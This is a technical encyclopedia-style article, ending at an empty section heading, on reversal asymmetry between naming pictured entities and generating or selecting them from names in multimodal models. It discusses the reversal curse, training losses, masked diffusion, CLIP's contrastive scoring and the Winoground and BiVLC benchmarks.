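# Reversal asymmetry in vision-language and text-to-image models

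## Two directions between a name and a picture

In AI models that work with both text and images, reversal asymmetry is a gap between the ability to name a pictured entity and the ability to find or draw that entity when given its name. An entity here is a particular person, object, place or work that has a name and an appearance. The gap counts as an asymmetry only if it is larger than the difference in difficulty between the two tasks would explain. The obvious comparison is the reversal curse, in which a text-only language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B. It is unclear whether the two failures are the same, partly because few experiments with pictures train one direction and then test exactly the opposite one.

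An invented person makes the possible tests easier to tell apart. Halsey Welson does not exist. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, paired the name with a synthetic portrait, one of 600 such pairs, and fine-tuned two models (that is, trained existing models a little further) to draw the portrait when prompted with the name. Since the pairing was new, anything a model can do to connect this name with this face should come from that training. There are four ways to look for the connection:

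- Naming. The model gets the portrait and has to produce "Halsey Welson".
- Selecting, which the technical literature also calls text-to-image retrieval. The model gets the name and a set of portraits, and has to choose the right one.
- Generating. The model gets the name and has to draw a new picture of Welson.
- Describing from memory. The model gets the name and no picture, and has to put into words what Welson looks like, for instance the eye colour or the hairstyle.

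Naming goes from a picture to a name, and generating goes from a name to a picture. Selecting runs in the same direction as generating but is less demanding, because the right face is already among the inputs. Describing from memory also starts from the name, but it produces text, so neither the input nor the output includes a picture. Aerni and colleagues trained generating and compared it with describing from memory. The reverse of the task they trained would be naming.

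### Which models can take which test

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. It can name and describe from memory, but it cannot draw. It can also select if its prompt has room for several pictures, by answering something like "the third one". Early examples such as Flamingo and LLaVA combined an already trained image component with an already trained language model, so the two parts had learned their concepts separately.

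A text-to-image model takes text and produces an image. In ordinary use, generating is the only one of the four tests it can take, since it can't output a name or a description.

A matching model, such as CLIP, scores how well an image and a text fit each other but does not generate sentences or pictures. It can select a portrait for a name by scoring every candidate against the name and taking the highest. It can also name a portrait, but only from a list of possible names that the experimenter supplies.

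A unified model both answers questions about images and generates images, so it can be given all four tests. Janus-Pro and Harmon, the two models that learned to draw Welson, are unified models. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, describes the joint training of such models as a mixture of plain language, image understanding data (image to text) and image generation data (text to image). Unified models are the most useful for studying reversal because naming and open-ended generation can both be tested in one model. If a vision-language model can name Welson and a separate text-to-image model cannot draw Welson, the difference is not evidence about reversal, because the second model may never have been trained on the relevant data.

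### The reversal curse in text

The text-only experiments are much cleaner than most of those with pictures. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 invent people and their descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements of these facts. Thirty of the facts always appeared with the name first, thirty always with the description first, and thirty in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements can be reversed. Each fact had thirty paraphrases per order, and the test questions used wordings that were not in the training data.

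The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave the exact answer for 50.0% of the name-first facts when given the name, and for 96.7% of the description-first facts when given the description. When the questions were reversed, it scored 0.0% and 0.1%. Smaller GPT-3 models and Llama-7b showed the same pattern, as did a run on about 40,000 documents. Berglund and colleagues also found it with instructions instead of facts. Llama-1 models scored above 80% when the training instructions put the question before the answer, as the test did, and below 7% when the instructions put the answer first.

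A model that scores zero might still give the right name a slightly raised probability without ever ranking it first. Berglund and colleagues tested for this by giving the model descriptions from the name-first set and comparing the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) it assigned to the right name with that of a random name from the same training data. Across twelve runs, three at each of four model sizes, they found no significant difference with either of two statistical tests. In one run of the largest model, the right name averaged −10.47 and the random name −10.28; in another, the figures were −10.87 and −11.15. The random name was slightly ahead in eleven of the twelve runs, but the runs share the same thirty facts, so these are not eleven independent findings. The lack of any detectable trace of the reverse link is a stronger result than wrong answers alone would be.

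GPT-3 models of every size could do the logic, correctly reversing a statement 97% to 100% of the time when it appeared in the prompt after three worked examples. But they could not use a fact from training in the order that the training had left out. The order matters because it determines what the model is trained to predict. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that reversal fell to 0% whenever the model had never had to predict the requested entity during training.

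The best-known example from the 2023 paper is also its weakest evidence. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. They then gave GPT-4 the parent from each of the resulting 1,573 pairs and asked for the child. It succeeded 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten tries was enough. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't say who her son is. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data, and Berglund and colleagues call this "not a direct test". They also used only pairs where GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its score in that direction is 100% by construction, and selecting on success in one direction makes the other look worse. In a LessWrong post about the paper, Berglund, Tong and colleagues noted that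 GPT-4 sometimes got the Tom Cruise example right with a different prompt.

All of these numbers come from 2023 models, and the celebrity figures should not be applied to current systems. The fine-tuning result has held up better. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, trained the newer Qwen-3.5-4B on parent–child facts in one order only. It scored 99% to 100% in that order and 1% to 3% in the other. Extra training data can improve reversed accuracy without stating the reversed facts. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), a Llama-3.2-1B model trained on 100 pairs scored zero on reversed questions, but accuracy rose to nearly 50% when the training set also included near-trivial identity statements, such as that the name of Bob is Bob.

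### What counts as a strict reversal

"A is B" and "B is A" are slightly misleading shorthand. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general definition, in which a model handles aRb but fails on bR⁻¹a. Here R is a relation between entities a and b, and R⁻¹ is its inverse. If R is "is the parent of", R⁻¹ is "is the child of". Jeon and colleagues add that the inverse has to be valid, meaning that the reversed answer follows from the fact the model learned. Swapping the words around "is" does not guarantee this.

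For names and pictures, a strict reversal keeps the same pair and the same two modalities but exchanges input and output. If a model learns to draw Welson from the name, the strict reversal is to name Welson from a picture, and vice versa. Selecting a picture that matches the name is a fair but easier substitute for drawing, since it also goes from name to image.

As in the text experiments, the training data must contain the name-picture pair in only one direction, and the test prompt must not restate it. Showing a model a captioned photograph of Welson and then asking it to pick Welson out of a line-up tests how it uses the prompt, and GPT-3 was already good at the text version of that task.

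A model can also fail a reversed question because it never learned how the two relations fit together. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) points out that most tests of the reversal curse do not fully separate the effect of word order from a failure to learn the inverse relation, such as how "father" relates to "son". Coda-Forno and colleagues designed their tests to reduce this problem. They trained their models on most facts in both directions, which teaches that the relation can be reversed, and on a small held-out set in the forward direction only. They then asked the reversed questions about the held-out set. The same design would work with faces. Researchers could train a unified model to name and to draw several hundred invented people, train it only to draw Welson, then show it Welson's portrait and ask for the name. The relation between a caption and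 a photograph is probably less of an obstacle than the one between "father" and "son", because a unified model has been trained on many examples in each direction.

In Daphne Barrington's case, the data matched each name with a single description. With pictures, a face still has one name, but any number of images can correctly show the person named. A test of image generation therefore has to accept any recognisable likeness, and somebody has to decide what is recognisable.

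Three other failures look similar and are not reversals:

- A model learns from text that Welson has red hair, and then draws Welson with brown hair. The knowledge has failed to pass from text to images, but the name is the input both times.
- A model draws Welson correctly and cannot say what colour the hair is. This is modal aphasia, which Aerni and colleagues describe as "a different failure mode" from the reversal curse.
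- A model puts the right name to Welson's portrait but cannot say where Welson was born, although it can when given the name in writing. The link from face to name works, and the step from there to the fact does not.

### Why raw scores in the two directions cannot be compared

Suppose a model names Welson's portrait correctly 60% of the time and picks it out of a line-up of four 70% of the time. These similar scores don't show that the model is about equally good in both directions, because guessing is more likely to succeed in the line-up. A blind guess would pick the right portrait 25% of the time but would almost never produce the right name without a list. Even a model that had memorised all 600 names and chose among them at random would be right once in 600 tries.

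The other problem is that one direction can be harder than the other, even in text-only models. Berglund and colleagues report scores of 50.0% for producing descriptions and 96.7% for producing names, both in the trained order. They attribute the gap partly to a name being easier to match exactly than a whole description. Lv and colleagues trained GLM-2B, a model that learns by filling in blanks, on facts that put the name first. It scored 72% when it had to produce the description and 88% when it had to produce the name, so it did better in the untrained order, the opposite of the usual reversal curse. They attribute this to short names being easier to generate than long descriptions.

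The mismatch is worse with pictures. A name is short and either right or wrong, but a portrait has to get the eyes, the hair and everything else right at once. A portrait can also be partly right, and a judge (often another model) has to score it. If a model names Welson from a picture but draws someone else when given the name, the two scores alone don't show whether it has no link from name to face or has one but is poor at drawing faces from few examples.

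Varying the training while keeping the task fixed is more informative. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* does this with simple computer-rendered scenes of coloured solids. The experimenters remove a concept, such as the colour yellow, from either the understanding data or the generation data. They compare the resulting model with a baseline trained on the concept in both and a control trained on it in neither. All runs have the same data and compute budgets. Yellow is not an entity in the sense used here, and its name was not new, but the same design works unchanged for Welson. The zero-exposure control, which was never trained on the pair, has the same test, judge and number of candidates as the other models, so chance and difficulty affect them all alike.

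The control can also score above chance, which is a reason to run it instead of only calculating the guessing rate. A name hints at sex, age and nationality, so a model that has never encountered Halsey Welson may still rule out half of a line-up. Without a control, the resulting score would look like evidence of a learned link between the name and the picture.

The three models together give a scale. Write $S_{one}$ for the score of the model trained in the opposite direction only, $S_{zero}$ for the control and $S_{both}$ for the model trained in both directions. The share of the possible gain that crosses over is then

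$$\frac{S_{one} - S_{zero}}{S_{both} - S_{zero}}$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model trained only to draw Welson picks the right name from a list of four 32% of the time, while the control manages 28% and the model trained both ways 95%. The share that crossed over is the 4-point gain over the control divided by the 67-point gain from training both ways, or about 6%, which could well be noise if the test set is small. The raw 32% would make this look like a modest success.

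All this requires training the model more than once, which is practical for an invented person. But nobody is going to retrain a frontier model with every photograph and mention of Tom Cruise removed.

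## What each training objective teaches

A model learns from a name–portrait pair by predicting part of it, called the prediction target, from the rest, called the context. The penalty for a bad prediction is called the loss. A captioning example and an image-generation example can contain the same name and the same portrait of Halsey Welson but have different targets. The text experiments suggest that the target largely determines which questions the model can answer later.

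### One pair under different losses

For naming, the portrait $I$ is context and the name is a sequence of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the word pieces that language models read and write. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{name}} = -\log p_\theta(w \mid I) = -\sum_{k} \log p_\theta(w_k \mid I, w_{<k})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Captioning uses the same formula with a longer text. If the model gives the first piece of "Halsey" a probability of 1% after reading the portrait, the penalty for that piece is about 4.6. At 90% it is about 0.1. Lowering the penalty can also change the image encoder, the component that reads the picture, so the model may get better at telling this face from others. But the formula never scores anything the model draws, so a model could reach the minimum and still be unable to produce a picture.

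For generating, the roles swap. Some models turn a picture into tokens too. In *MMaDA*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025) convert a 512 × 512 image into 1,024 codes, each from a list of 8,192. With codes $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{draw}} = -\log p_\theta(z \mid w) = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(z_i \mid w, z_{<i})$$

The model now pays for wrong codes around the eyes or the hair and pays nothing for being unable to write "Halsey Welson".

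Many image generators use continuous values instead of codes. In denoising, the training program mixes the portrait $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get a spoiled version $x_t$, and the model has to predict the noise. In flow matching, $x_t = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$, and the model has to predict the direction from portrait to noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, w)\|^2 \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|(\epsilon - x) - v_\theta(x_t, t, w)\|^2$$

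The text-to-image losses are squared errors rather than log-probabilities, but the portrait is still the target and the name the context. The model probably learns most of the link between name and face when the noise is heavy, because the name is then almost the only clue to whose face it is.

A unified model usually has one loss of each kind. According to Yang and colleagues, Emu3 and Janus use next-token prediction for both text and images, while Transfusion uses next-token prediction for text and denoising for images. If the Welson pair occurs only in the generation data, it contributes only to the drawing loss.

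When a model is trained to predict every token in a sequence that puts the name $w$ before the image codes $z$, the total loss is $-\log p(w) - \log p(z \mid w)$. The model learns to predict the name, but only before any of the portrait appears. To learn to name a face, it has to be trained to predict the name from the face.

Bayes' rule relates the two directions: $p(z \mid w) = p(w \mid z)\,p(z)/p(w)$. But a network computes each direction separately, so training it on one does not ensure that its answers in the other will be consistent. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) is named for the general failure, in which a model learns a joint distribution under one split into context and prediction but not under another. The reversal curse is a special case of this failure.

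### What the text experiments isolate

Kitouni and colleagues tested this with arbitrary key–value pairs. Models trained on next-token prediction recalled values from keys with 100% accuracy, but keys from values with 0% accuracy. Adding a copy of every sequence with its tokens in reverse order left accuracy on keys from values at 0%. A likely reason is that the copy also reverses the tokens within each key, so the model still never learns to predict a multi-token key in its normal order from the value.

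*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, by Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), supports that reading. On a symbolic task where standard training scored 0%, word-by-word reversal reached 95.8% for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names. Reversing the sentence while keeping each name intact gave 100% at every name length. The objective was still next-token prediction, and only the data had changed. The counterpart for images is to train on each captioned image twice, once for captioning and once for generation.

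The most direct evidence on prediction targets comes from Coda-Forno and colleagues, who used four benchmarks:

- Simple Reversal has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse, which makes 40,000 statements. The model trains from scratch, and 200 facts appear in the forward direction only.
- Nonsense Entities has 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".
- Fictional Celebrity takes its people and descriptions from Berglund and colleagues.
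- Semantic Structure is a hierarchy of 110 categories with invented names, in which "gruds" are a type of "abmes".

Plain next-token training scored near zero on all four benchmarks. Masked language modelling, which hides some tokens and has the model predict them from the text on both sides, did better. So did giving a next-token model a copy of the statement with gaps, followed by the complete statement, and computing the loss only on the complete statement. The table gives reversal accuracy for three of the benchmarks. In the last column, the training never hid the source, which is the entity that the reversed question asks for.

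| Benchmark | Masked language model | Next-token model with masked copy | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns can't be compared fairly on the language benchmarks because the masked model was BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the other was Gemma-3 4B. The drop to zero is the important result. On Simple Reversal, hiding the source was almost enough for the next-token model to succeed, but the masked model succeeded reliably only when training sometimes hid the source and sometimes the target entity.

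Another test in the appendix is arguably more relevant to pictures. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model on statements of the form "A > B" but never hid B. When they gave it "A >" and asked for B, the same order as in training, it scored 0%, even though it had used B as a clue at every training step. A model trained only to draw Welson is in a similar position with her name. It can write the tokens, since they are targets in plenty of other text, but it hasn't been trained to write them in response to her face.

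When reversal works, the model may have learned a fact and its reverse as two separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared internal activations at the point where the model produces its answer, averaging over 20 facts, and found that the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. They also trained a linear classifier to distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from steps to other stored facts. The classifier did no better than chance for the next-token model with masked copies when the other fact was unrelated, and for the masked language model when the other fact shared the same source. These results fit two separate entries better than one entry that can be used in either direction, though a linear classifier would miss a more complicated connection between them.

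### One concept or two

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose a different cause. They conjecture that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, represents an entity differently when it reads the name as the subject of a sentence than when it has to predict the name as the answer. What it learns about the entity in one role would then not carry over to the other.

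To test this, Wang and Sun removed names altogether. They gave each entity and each relation its own learnable vector and trained an ordinary transformer to predict the second entity of a fact from the first entity and the relation. The training data included many facts in both directions, plus facts about a separate set of entities, each fact shown in only one randomly chosen direction. On the missing directions, the model's mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.975, depending on its depth and the number of entities. (This score averages one divided by the rank of the right answer, so 1 means the right answer always came first.) When they replaced the vectors with two-token names, accuracy fell to 0.0% at every depth.

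This counts against a strong version of the prediction-target account. The concept-level model was never trained to predict the source from the target in the held-out facts, yet it could do so afterwards. Each entity appeared in six relations whose directions were chosen at random, so almost every entity was a target in some other fact, but each held-out fact was trained in only one direction. Transformers in general therefore don't need to be trained on both directions of every fact, even if the models that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested did.

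Wang and Sun then restored the names and changed what the model predicts. In their joint-embedding design, the lower layers turn a name into a vector, and the upper layers predict the answer's vector instead of its tokens. A contrastive loss rewards predictions that are closer to the correct entity's vector than to those of other entities in the batch. An entity now has the same kind of representation whether it is the subject or the answer. The mean reciprocal rank on reversed facts was 0.864 with one lower and one upper layer, 0.533 with three of each, and 0.230 with three lower and eighteen upper layers.

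They attribute the decline with depth to interference between entities. Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors of two entities, computed from activations $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by the same weights. Ignoring some details of the layer, one training step of size $\eta$ on a loss $L$ changes $a$ by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\|\alpha\|^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

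The second term is spillover from what the model is learning about $b$, and it grows with the overlap between the activations. In the experiments, overlap came from people sharing a first or last name. When twenty entities shared each part of a name, the scores of some deeper models fell to nearly zero. Memory layers, which give different names almost separate storage, improved the results a lot, but only when combined with the joint-embedding design.

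The design is more a demonstration than a remedy, because Wang and Sun had to know in advance where in the network the concepts would form, and the memory layers rely on every entity having exactly one name. A person has many possible photographs, so it is unclear how either would transfer to faces.

### Hiding either side

Masked training can teach both directions from one statement, because the model learns to predict either side of "A is B" from the other when that side is hidden. Lv and colleagues attributed the reversal curse partly to the training objective in 2023, but bidirectional context alone is not enough to fix it. In the key–value test, Kitouni and colleagues got only 21% forward and 22% backward from a model with a fixed masking rate. A small fixed rate rarely hides a whole multi-token name, so the model can predict the hidden tokens from the rest of the name. Drawing the rate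 at random between 0 and 1 for each example gave 100% in both directions. On 10,000 invented biographies, the same method recovered names from birth dates 68% of the time, against 0% for next-token training, although the backward direction took many times longer to learn.

Masked diffusion models are trained with this kind of random masking and generate by filling in a fully hidden sequence over several steps. Jeon and colleagues point out that the usual explanation of their advantage is incomplete. Training on "[hidden] is B" teaches the model to recover A when B is on the right, but the reversed question is "B is [hidden]", with B on the left. Nothing in the objective implies that learning the first should help with the second.

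Their answer, which they prove for a one-layer model, separates what the model stores from how it finds it. When token B is visible at position $j$, its contribution to the score of candidate A at hidden position $i$ is

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

Training a model to recover A from "[hidden] is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$, which measures how strongly B supports A regardless of their positions. The model uses the same value to recover A from "B is [hidden]". The attention $\alpha_{i,j}$ from position $i$ to position $j$ may differ between the two orders, but it tends to stay correlated under common relative position encodings. Left-to-right training on "A is B" instead raises $Y_{B,A}$, which doesn't help with the reversed question. In a two-token version of the left-to-right model, starting from zero, the probability of the reversed answer stays at chance however long the model trains.

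Experiments with one-layer models fit the theory. On sequences of ten tokens, the masked model scored 99% forward and 43% in reverse, while the left-to-right model scored nearly 100% and 0%. Changing only the position encoding raised the masked model's reverse score from 11.5%, with an encoding that mixes position into the stored content, to 99.8%, with one that leaves the content part of the attention score intact. In larger models, which the proofs don't cover, Jeon and colleagues also found that attention in the two orders was correlated and that the probability of the reversed answer rose during forward-only training. After training on parent-to-child facts, the masked models LLaDA and Dream scored 48.3% and 50.0% in reverse, compared with 15.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

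He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, describe much the same result as a failure. They trained LLaDA on statements such as "A's parent is B", and it correctly answered 92.00% of questions in that form but only 46.73% of questions like "Who is B's child?". Jeon and colleagues' corresponding figures for LLaDA in the child-to-parent direction are 87.7% and 43.7%. The two groups report similar figures and differ mainly in whether they compare the reverse score with the forward score or with a left-to-right model's reverse score.

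Direction accounts for only part of the gap, and much of the trouble seems to be unfamiliar wording. The question "Whose child is A?" follows the same direction as the training data, yet accuracy on it was 24.45%, almost the same as the 24.92% on the reversed question "Whose parent is B?". In their second training stage, He and colleagues also kept each question fully visible and hid only the answer, which is one-directional training even in a masked model.

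### What this predicts for unified models that mask

The same distinction matters for images, because "masked" covers at least two ways of training a unified model. Muddit (Shi, Bai and colleagues, 2025) hides tokens from only one modality in each example and uses the other purely as context. Half of each pretraining batch trains the model to generate images from text and half to generate text from images, with the same loss formula for both.

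If the Welson pair appears in both halves, the model trains directly on both directions. If it appears only in the text-to-image half, the model is never trained to predict her name from her face. In the notation of Jeon and colleagues, training raises the support that the name gives to the portrait but doesn't change the support that the portrait gives to the name. Their theory explains why a learned link survives a change of position, but it doesn't imply that the model learns a link that training never scored. So a Muddit trained in only one direction should show the reversal curse much as a next-token model does.

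MMaDA's pretraining loss covers hidden tokens of both kinds:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unify}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[x_t^i = \text{hidden}]\,\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

where $x_0$ is the original sequence, $x_t$ is the version with a fraction $t$ of its tokens hidden, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ restricts the sum to hidden positions. *Omni-Diffusion* (2026) applies a loss of this type to text, speech and image tokens in one joint sequence. If the masking can fall on either part of the sequence, a single captioned portrait can teach naming at one step and generating at the next. A reversal asymmetry that remained would need some other explanation, such as unequal practice.

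The model could well get unequal practice in the two directions, or just little in either. Suppose Welson's name has four tokens and the masking rate is uniform between 0 and 1 and shared by text and image. The chance that all four name tokens are hidden while the rate is below one half is $\int_0^{0.5} t^4\,dt$, or about 0.6%. The chance that all four are visible while the rate is above one half is the same. In most other examples, part of the name is visible or the portrait is mostly hidden. The model still learns something from these, but few resemble the test. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, also argues against a shared rate, on the ground that a hidden word usually carries more meaning than a hidden image patch.

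Later training can remove the symmetry. MMaDA's fine-tuning hides only the response, and Muddit's instruction tuning hides only the answer. Adding Welson to either model at that stage, with the name in the prompt and the portrait in the response, trains the model only from name to portrait.

Nobody seems to have tested any of this on names. Shi and colleagues evaluated Muddit on captioning, visual question answering and image generation, where it scored 0.61 overall on GenEval. These tests check things like counting and whether two requested objects appear, but they don't involve introducing a new entity in one direction and testing for it in the other. Muddit would be convenient for such a test, since switching direction only means changing which side is hidden.

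### Shared and separate image pathways

On the prediction-target account, a shared backbone (one central network for both understanding and generation) should do little for a pair trained in only one direction, though it is often why people expect the two tasks to help each other. A model trained only to draw Welson should name her no better than the zero-exposure control. Training it on a few captioning examples of her should help far more than any change in architecture.

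Wang and Sun's account allows more transfer, under two conditions. The model would need to represent Welson's face the same way when it reads a portrait and when it draws one, and it would need training in both directions on enough other people to learn how the directions relate. Their smallest successful concept-level run used 2,500 such entities, so a failure with a few hundred faces would be only weak evidence against their account.

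Using the same image codes for input and output, as MMaDA does, only partly meets the first condition. Wang and Sun's text models also read and wrote the same tokens, yet they scored 0.0%, even when the input and output tokens shared the same vectors. A thousand image codes represent how a face looks more than they represent a concept of the person.

Both accounts predict very little transfer when the pathways are separate. *Lavida-O* (2025) sends tokens through different branches for understanding and generation. *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025) describes Dual Diffusion as having one denoiser for text and another for images. In such models, learning to draw Welson mostly changes the parts that produce images, while different parts process her portrait when the model is asked to name her. Even Muddit has a small split on the text side, where a frozen CLIP encoder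 reads the name and a newly trained output layer writes it.

A useful test would therefore compare models with shared and separate pathways on an entity trained in only one direction, with the data and the other entities held fixed. If naming transferred to the untrained direction only in the shared model, that would favour Wang and Sun's explanation. If it transferred in neither, despite thousands of other people trained in both directions, the prediction target would look like the better explanation. Testing an entity trained in both directions wouldn't distinguish the two, because each side would have been a prediction target, and even a model with fully separate pathways could learn both links.

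## Choosing among candidates: matching models, and one-way models used in reverse

CLIP, the best-known matching model, learns to identify which texts and pictures in a batch belong together. This trains both directions at once, from text to picture and from picture to text. CLIP doesn't learn to produce text, as a model trained with a captioning loss does, or pictures, as a model trained with a drawing loss does.

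Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. They first tried training a transformer to write captions, but it learned to recognise the object categories of ImageNet, a standard benchmark, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words a caption contained and ignored their order. Training the simpler model to match whole captions to images instead made it about four times more efficient again.

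### One table of scores, read two ways

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns picture $i$ into a vector $u_i$, and a text encoder, which turns text $j$ into a vector $v_j$. Both vectors have length 1, and the score of the pair is their dot product, $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$. A batch of $N$ pairs therefore gives an $N \times N$ table of scores, with the true pairs on the diagonal. CLIP's batches had 32,768 pairs, so each table had over a billion entries. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) writes the loss out as the average of two parts:

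$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{T \to I} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$, which CLIP learns during training, sets how much a small difference in score matters. The image-to-text part compares each true pair with the rest of its row, which is equivalent to choosing a name for a picture from a list. The text-to-image part compares the same pair with the rest of its column, or chooses a picture for a name. If Halsey Welson's captioned portrait is in the batch, both parts raise the score of her face with her name. A single caption therefore trains the link in both directions, which it doesn't do under a captioning or drawing loss.

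The two directions can still give different answers. Here is a made-up table for three people, where image A shows the person called a, and so on:

| | Name a | Name b | Name c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Image B | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Image C | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The correct name has the highest score in every row, so the model names every image correctly. The highest score in the first column is 0.33, for image B, so the model selects image B for name a. Image A and name a score 0.30 in both tests, which is the highest score in the row for image A but not in the column for name a.

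Image B causes the trouble because it scores highly with more than its own name. Adding a constant to a whole row, which I will call an image offset, can change which image is selected for a name, but it can't change any naming decision, because all the scores for that image move together. Lowering image B's row by 0.05 makes all six answers in the table correct. A name offset, added to a whole column, can change naming decisions but not which image is selected.

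CLIP's loss does penalise the mistake. At $\tau = 0.01$, the lowest temperature its training allowed, the image-to-text part of the loss on this table is 0.045 and the text-to-image part is 1.017, nearly all of it from name a. The image-to-text part alone would do little about the offset, because its changes to the scores in a row add up to zero, though shared weights could still shift the row indirectly. Training a matching model with only the image-to-text part would probably produce a model that could select names for an image but had unconstrained image offsets.

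Even the full loss compares only pictures in the same batch. If batches are random, two particular image-text pairs among the 400 million have roughly a 1 in 380 chance of sharing a batch at least once during CLIP's 32 passes through the data, so CLIP usually won't have compared Welson directly with her closest lookalike.

### Measured gaps: Winoground and BiVLC

Two benchmarks test both directions on small tables of this kind. Each example in Winoground, from 2022, has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". A model earns the text score if it picks the right caption for both images, and the image score if it picks the right image for both captions. Random guessing would earn each score 25% of the time. On images A and B and names a and b from the table above, the model would earn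 the text score but not the image score.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, report a text score of 31.3% and an image score of 11.0% for the standard CLIP-based method. The image score is far below the 25% expected from a model that guesses independently which image fits each caption. The most likely explanation is that one image often scores higher than the other for both captions, which a large image offset would cause.

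Winoground is a poor basis for anything more precise, though. It has only 400 examples, and just 171 of them test how the parts of a scene fit together. Others depend on common-sense reasoning or on spotting small, blurry objects. Partly for this reason, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2024) built a larger benchmark in *BIVLC*. They started from SugarCrepe, a test that gives a model a photograph and two captions, one of them subtly wrong. For each wrong caption they generated four images, and human annotators picked the best one or rejected all four. A second round removed examples where the new image also fitted the original caption. The two rounds discarded 61% of the examples and left 2,933, each with two images and two captions.

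| | Right caption for both images | Right image for both captions | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 90.4% | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| CLIP | 75.8% | 52.4% | 49.1% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on COCO | 82.8% | 63.9% | 61.0% |
| Open CapPa | 57.7% | 56.2% | 42.0% |
| VQAScore-XXL | 86.2% | 81.9% | 76.5% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

COCO is a collection of captioned photographs, Open CapPa is a captioning model, and VQAScore-XXL uses an 11-billion-parameter generative model to score captions. CLIP's gap between the two directions is 23 points, while humans do slightly better at choosing images. Chance is the same in both directions and the same four scores determine both results, so this comparison avoids most of the problems with comparing raw naming and drawing scores.

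It is tempting to conclude that CLIP lacks some of the text-to-image information, but a little algebra shows otherwise. Suppose the model picks the right caption for both images, so $s_{11} > s_{12}$ and $s_{22} > s_{21}$. Adding these and rearranging gives

$$s_{21} - s_{11} < s_{22} - s_{12}$$

We can correct the other direction with any number $r$ between the two sides. Adding $r$ to both of image 1's scores gives $s_{11} + r > s_{21}$ and $s_{22} > s_{12} + r$, so both captions now get the right image. In about 27% of BiVLC's examples (75.8% minus 49.1%), CLIP chose the right caption for both images but the wrong image for at least one caption. In each of these examples, adding a suitable offset to one image's scores would correct the errors. Finding that offset without knowing the answers is harder, and it may differ between examples.

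The construction of BiVLC may account for some of the gap. Each example pairs a real photograph with a generated image. Miranda and colleagues checked that a model can't do well just by telling real material from synthetic. But if CLIP systematically scored generated images higher or lower than photographs, it would still lose points in the text-to-image direction only. The size of the gap also depends on the model. It is 4 points for VQAScore-XXL and under 2 for Open CapPa, although Open CapPa does badly in both directions.

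These figures describe models from 2021 to 2024 and shouldn't be read as estimates for current vision-language models. They also concern composed captions rather than names. CLIP can fail on such captions because it mixes up which colour goes with which object, a problem that researchers also call "binding". Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but not Uni-Modally*, found that each encoder preserves those pairings but that CLIP loses the information when it matches image to text. None of this bears directly on cross-modal binding, the link between Welson's name and her face. The same arithmetic applies to names, though, so a model can score well on naming from a list and badly on selecting even when it has the link in both directions.

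### Naming with a model that only draws

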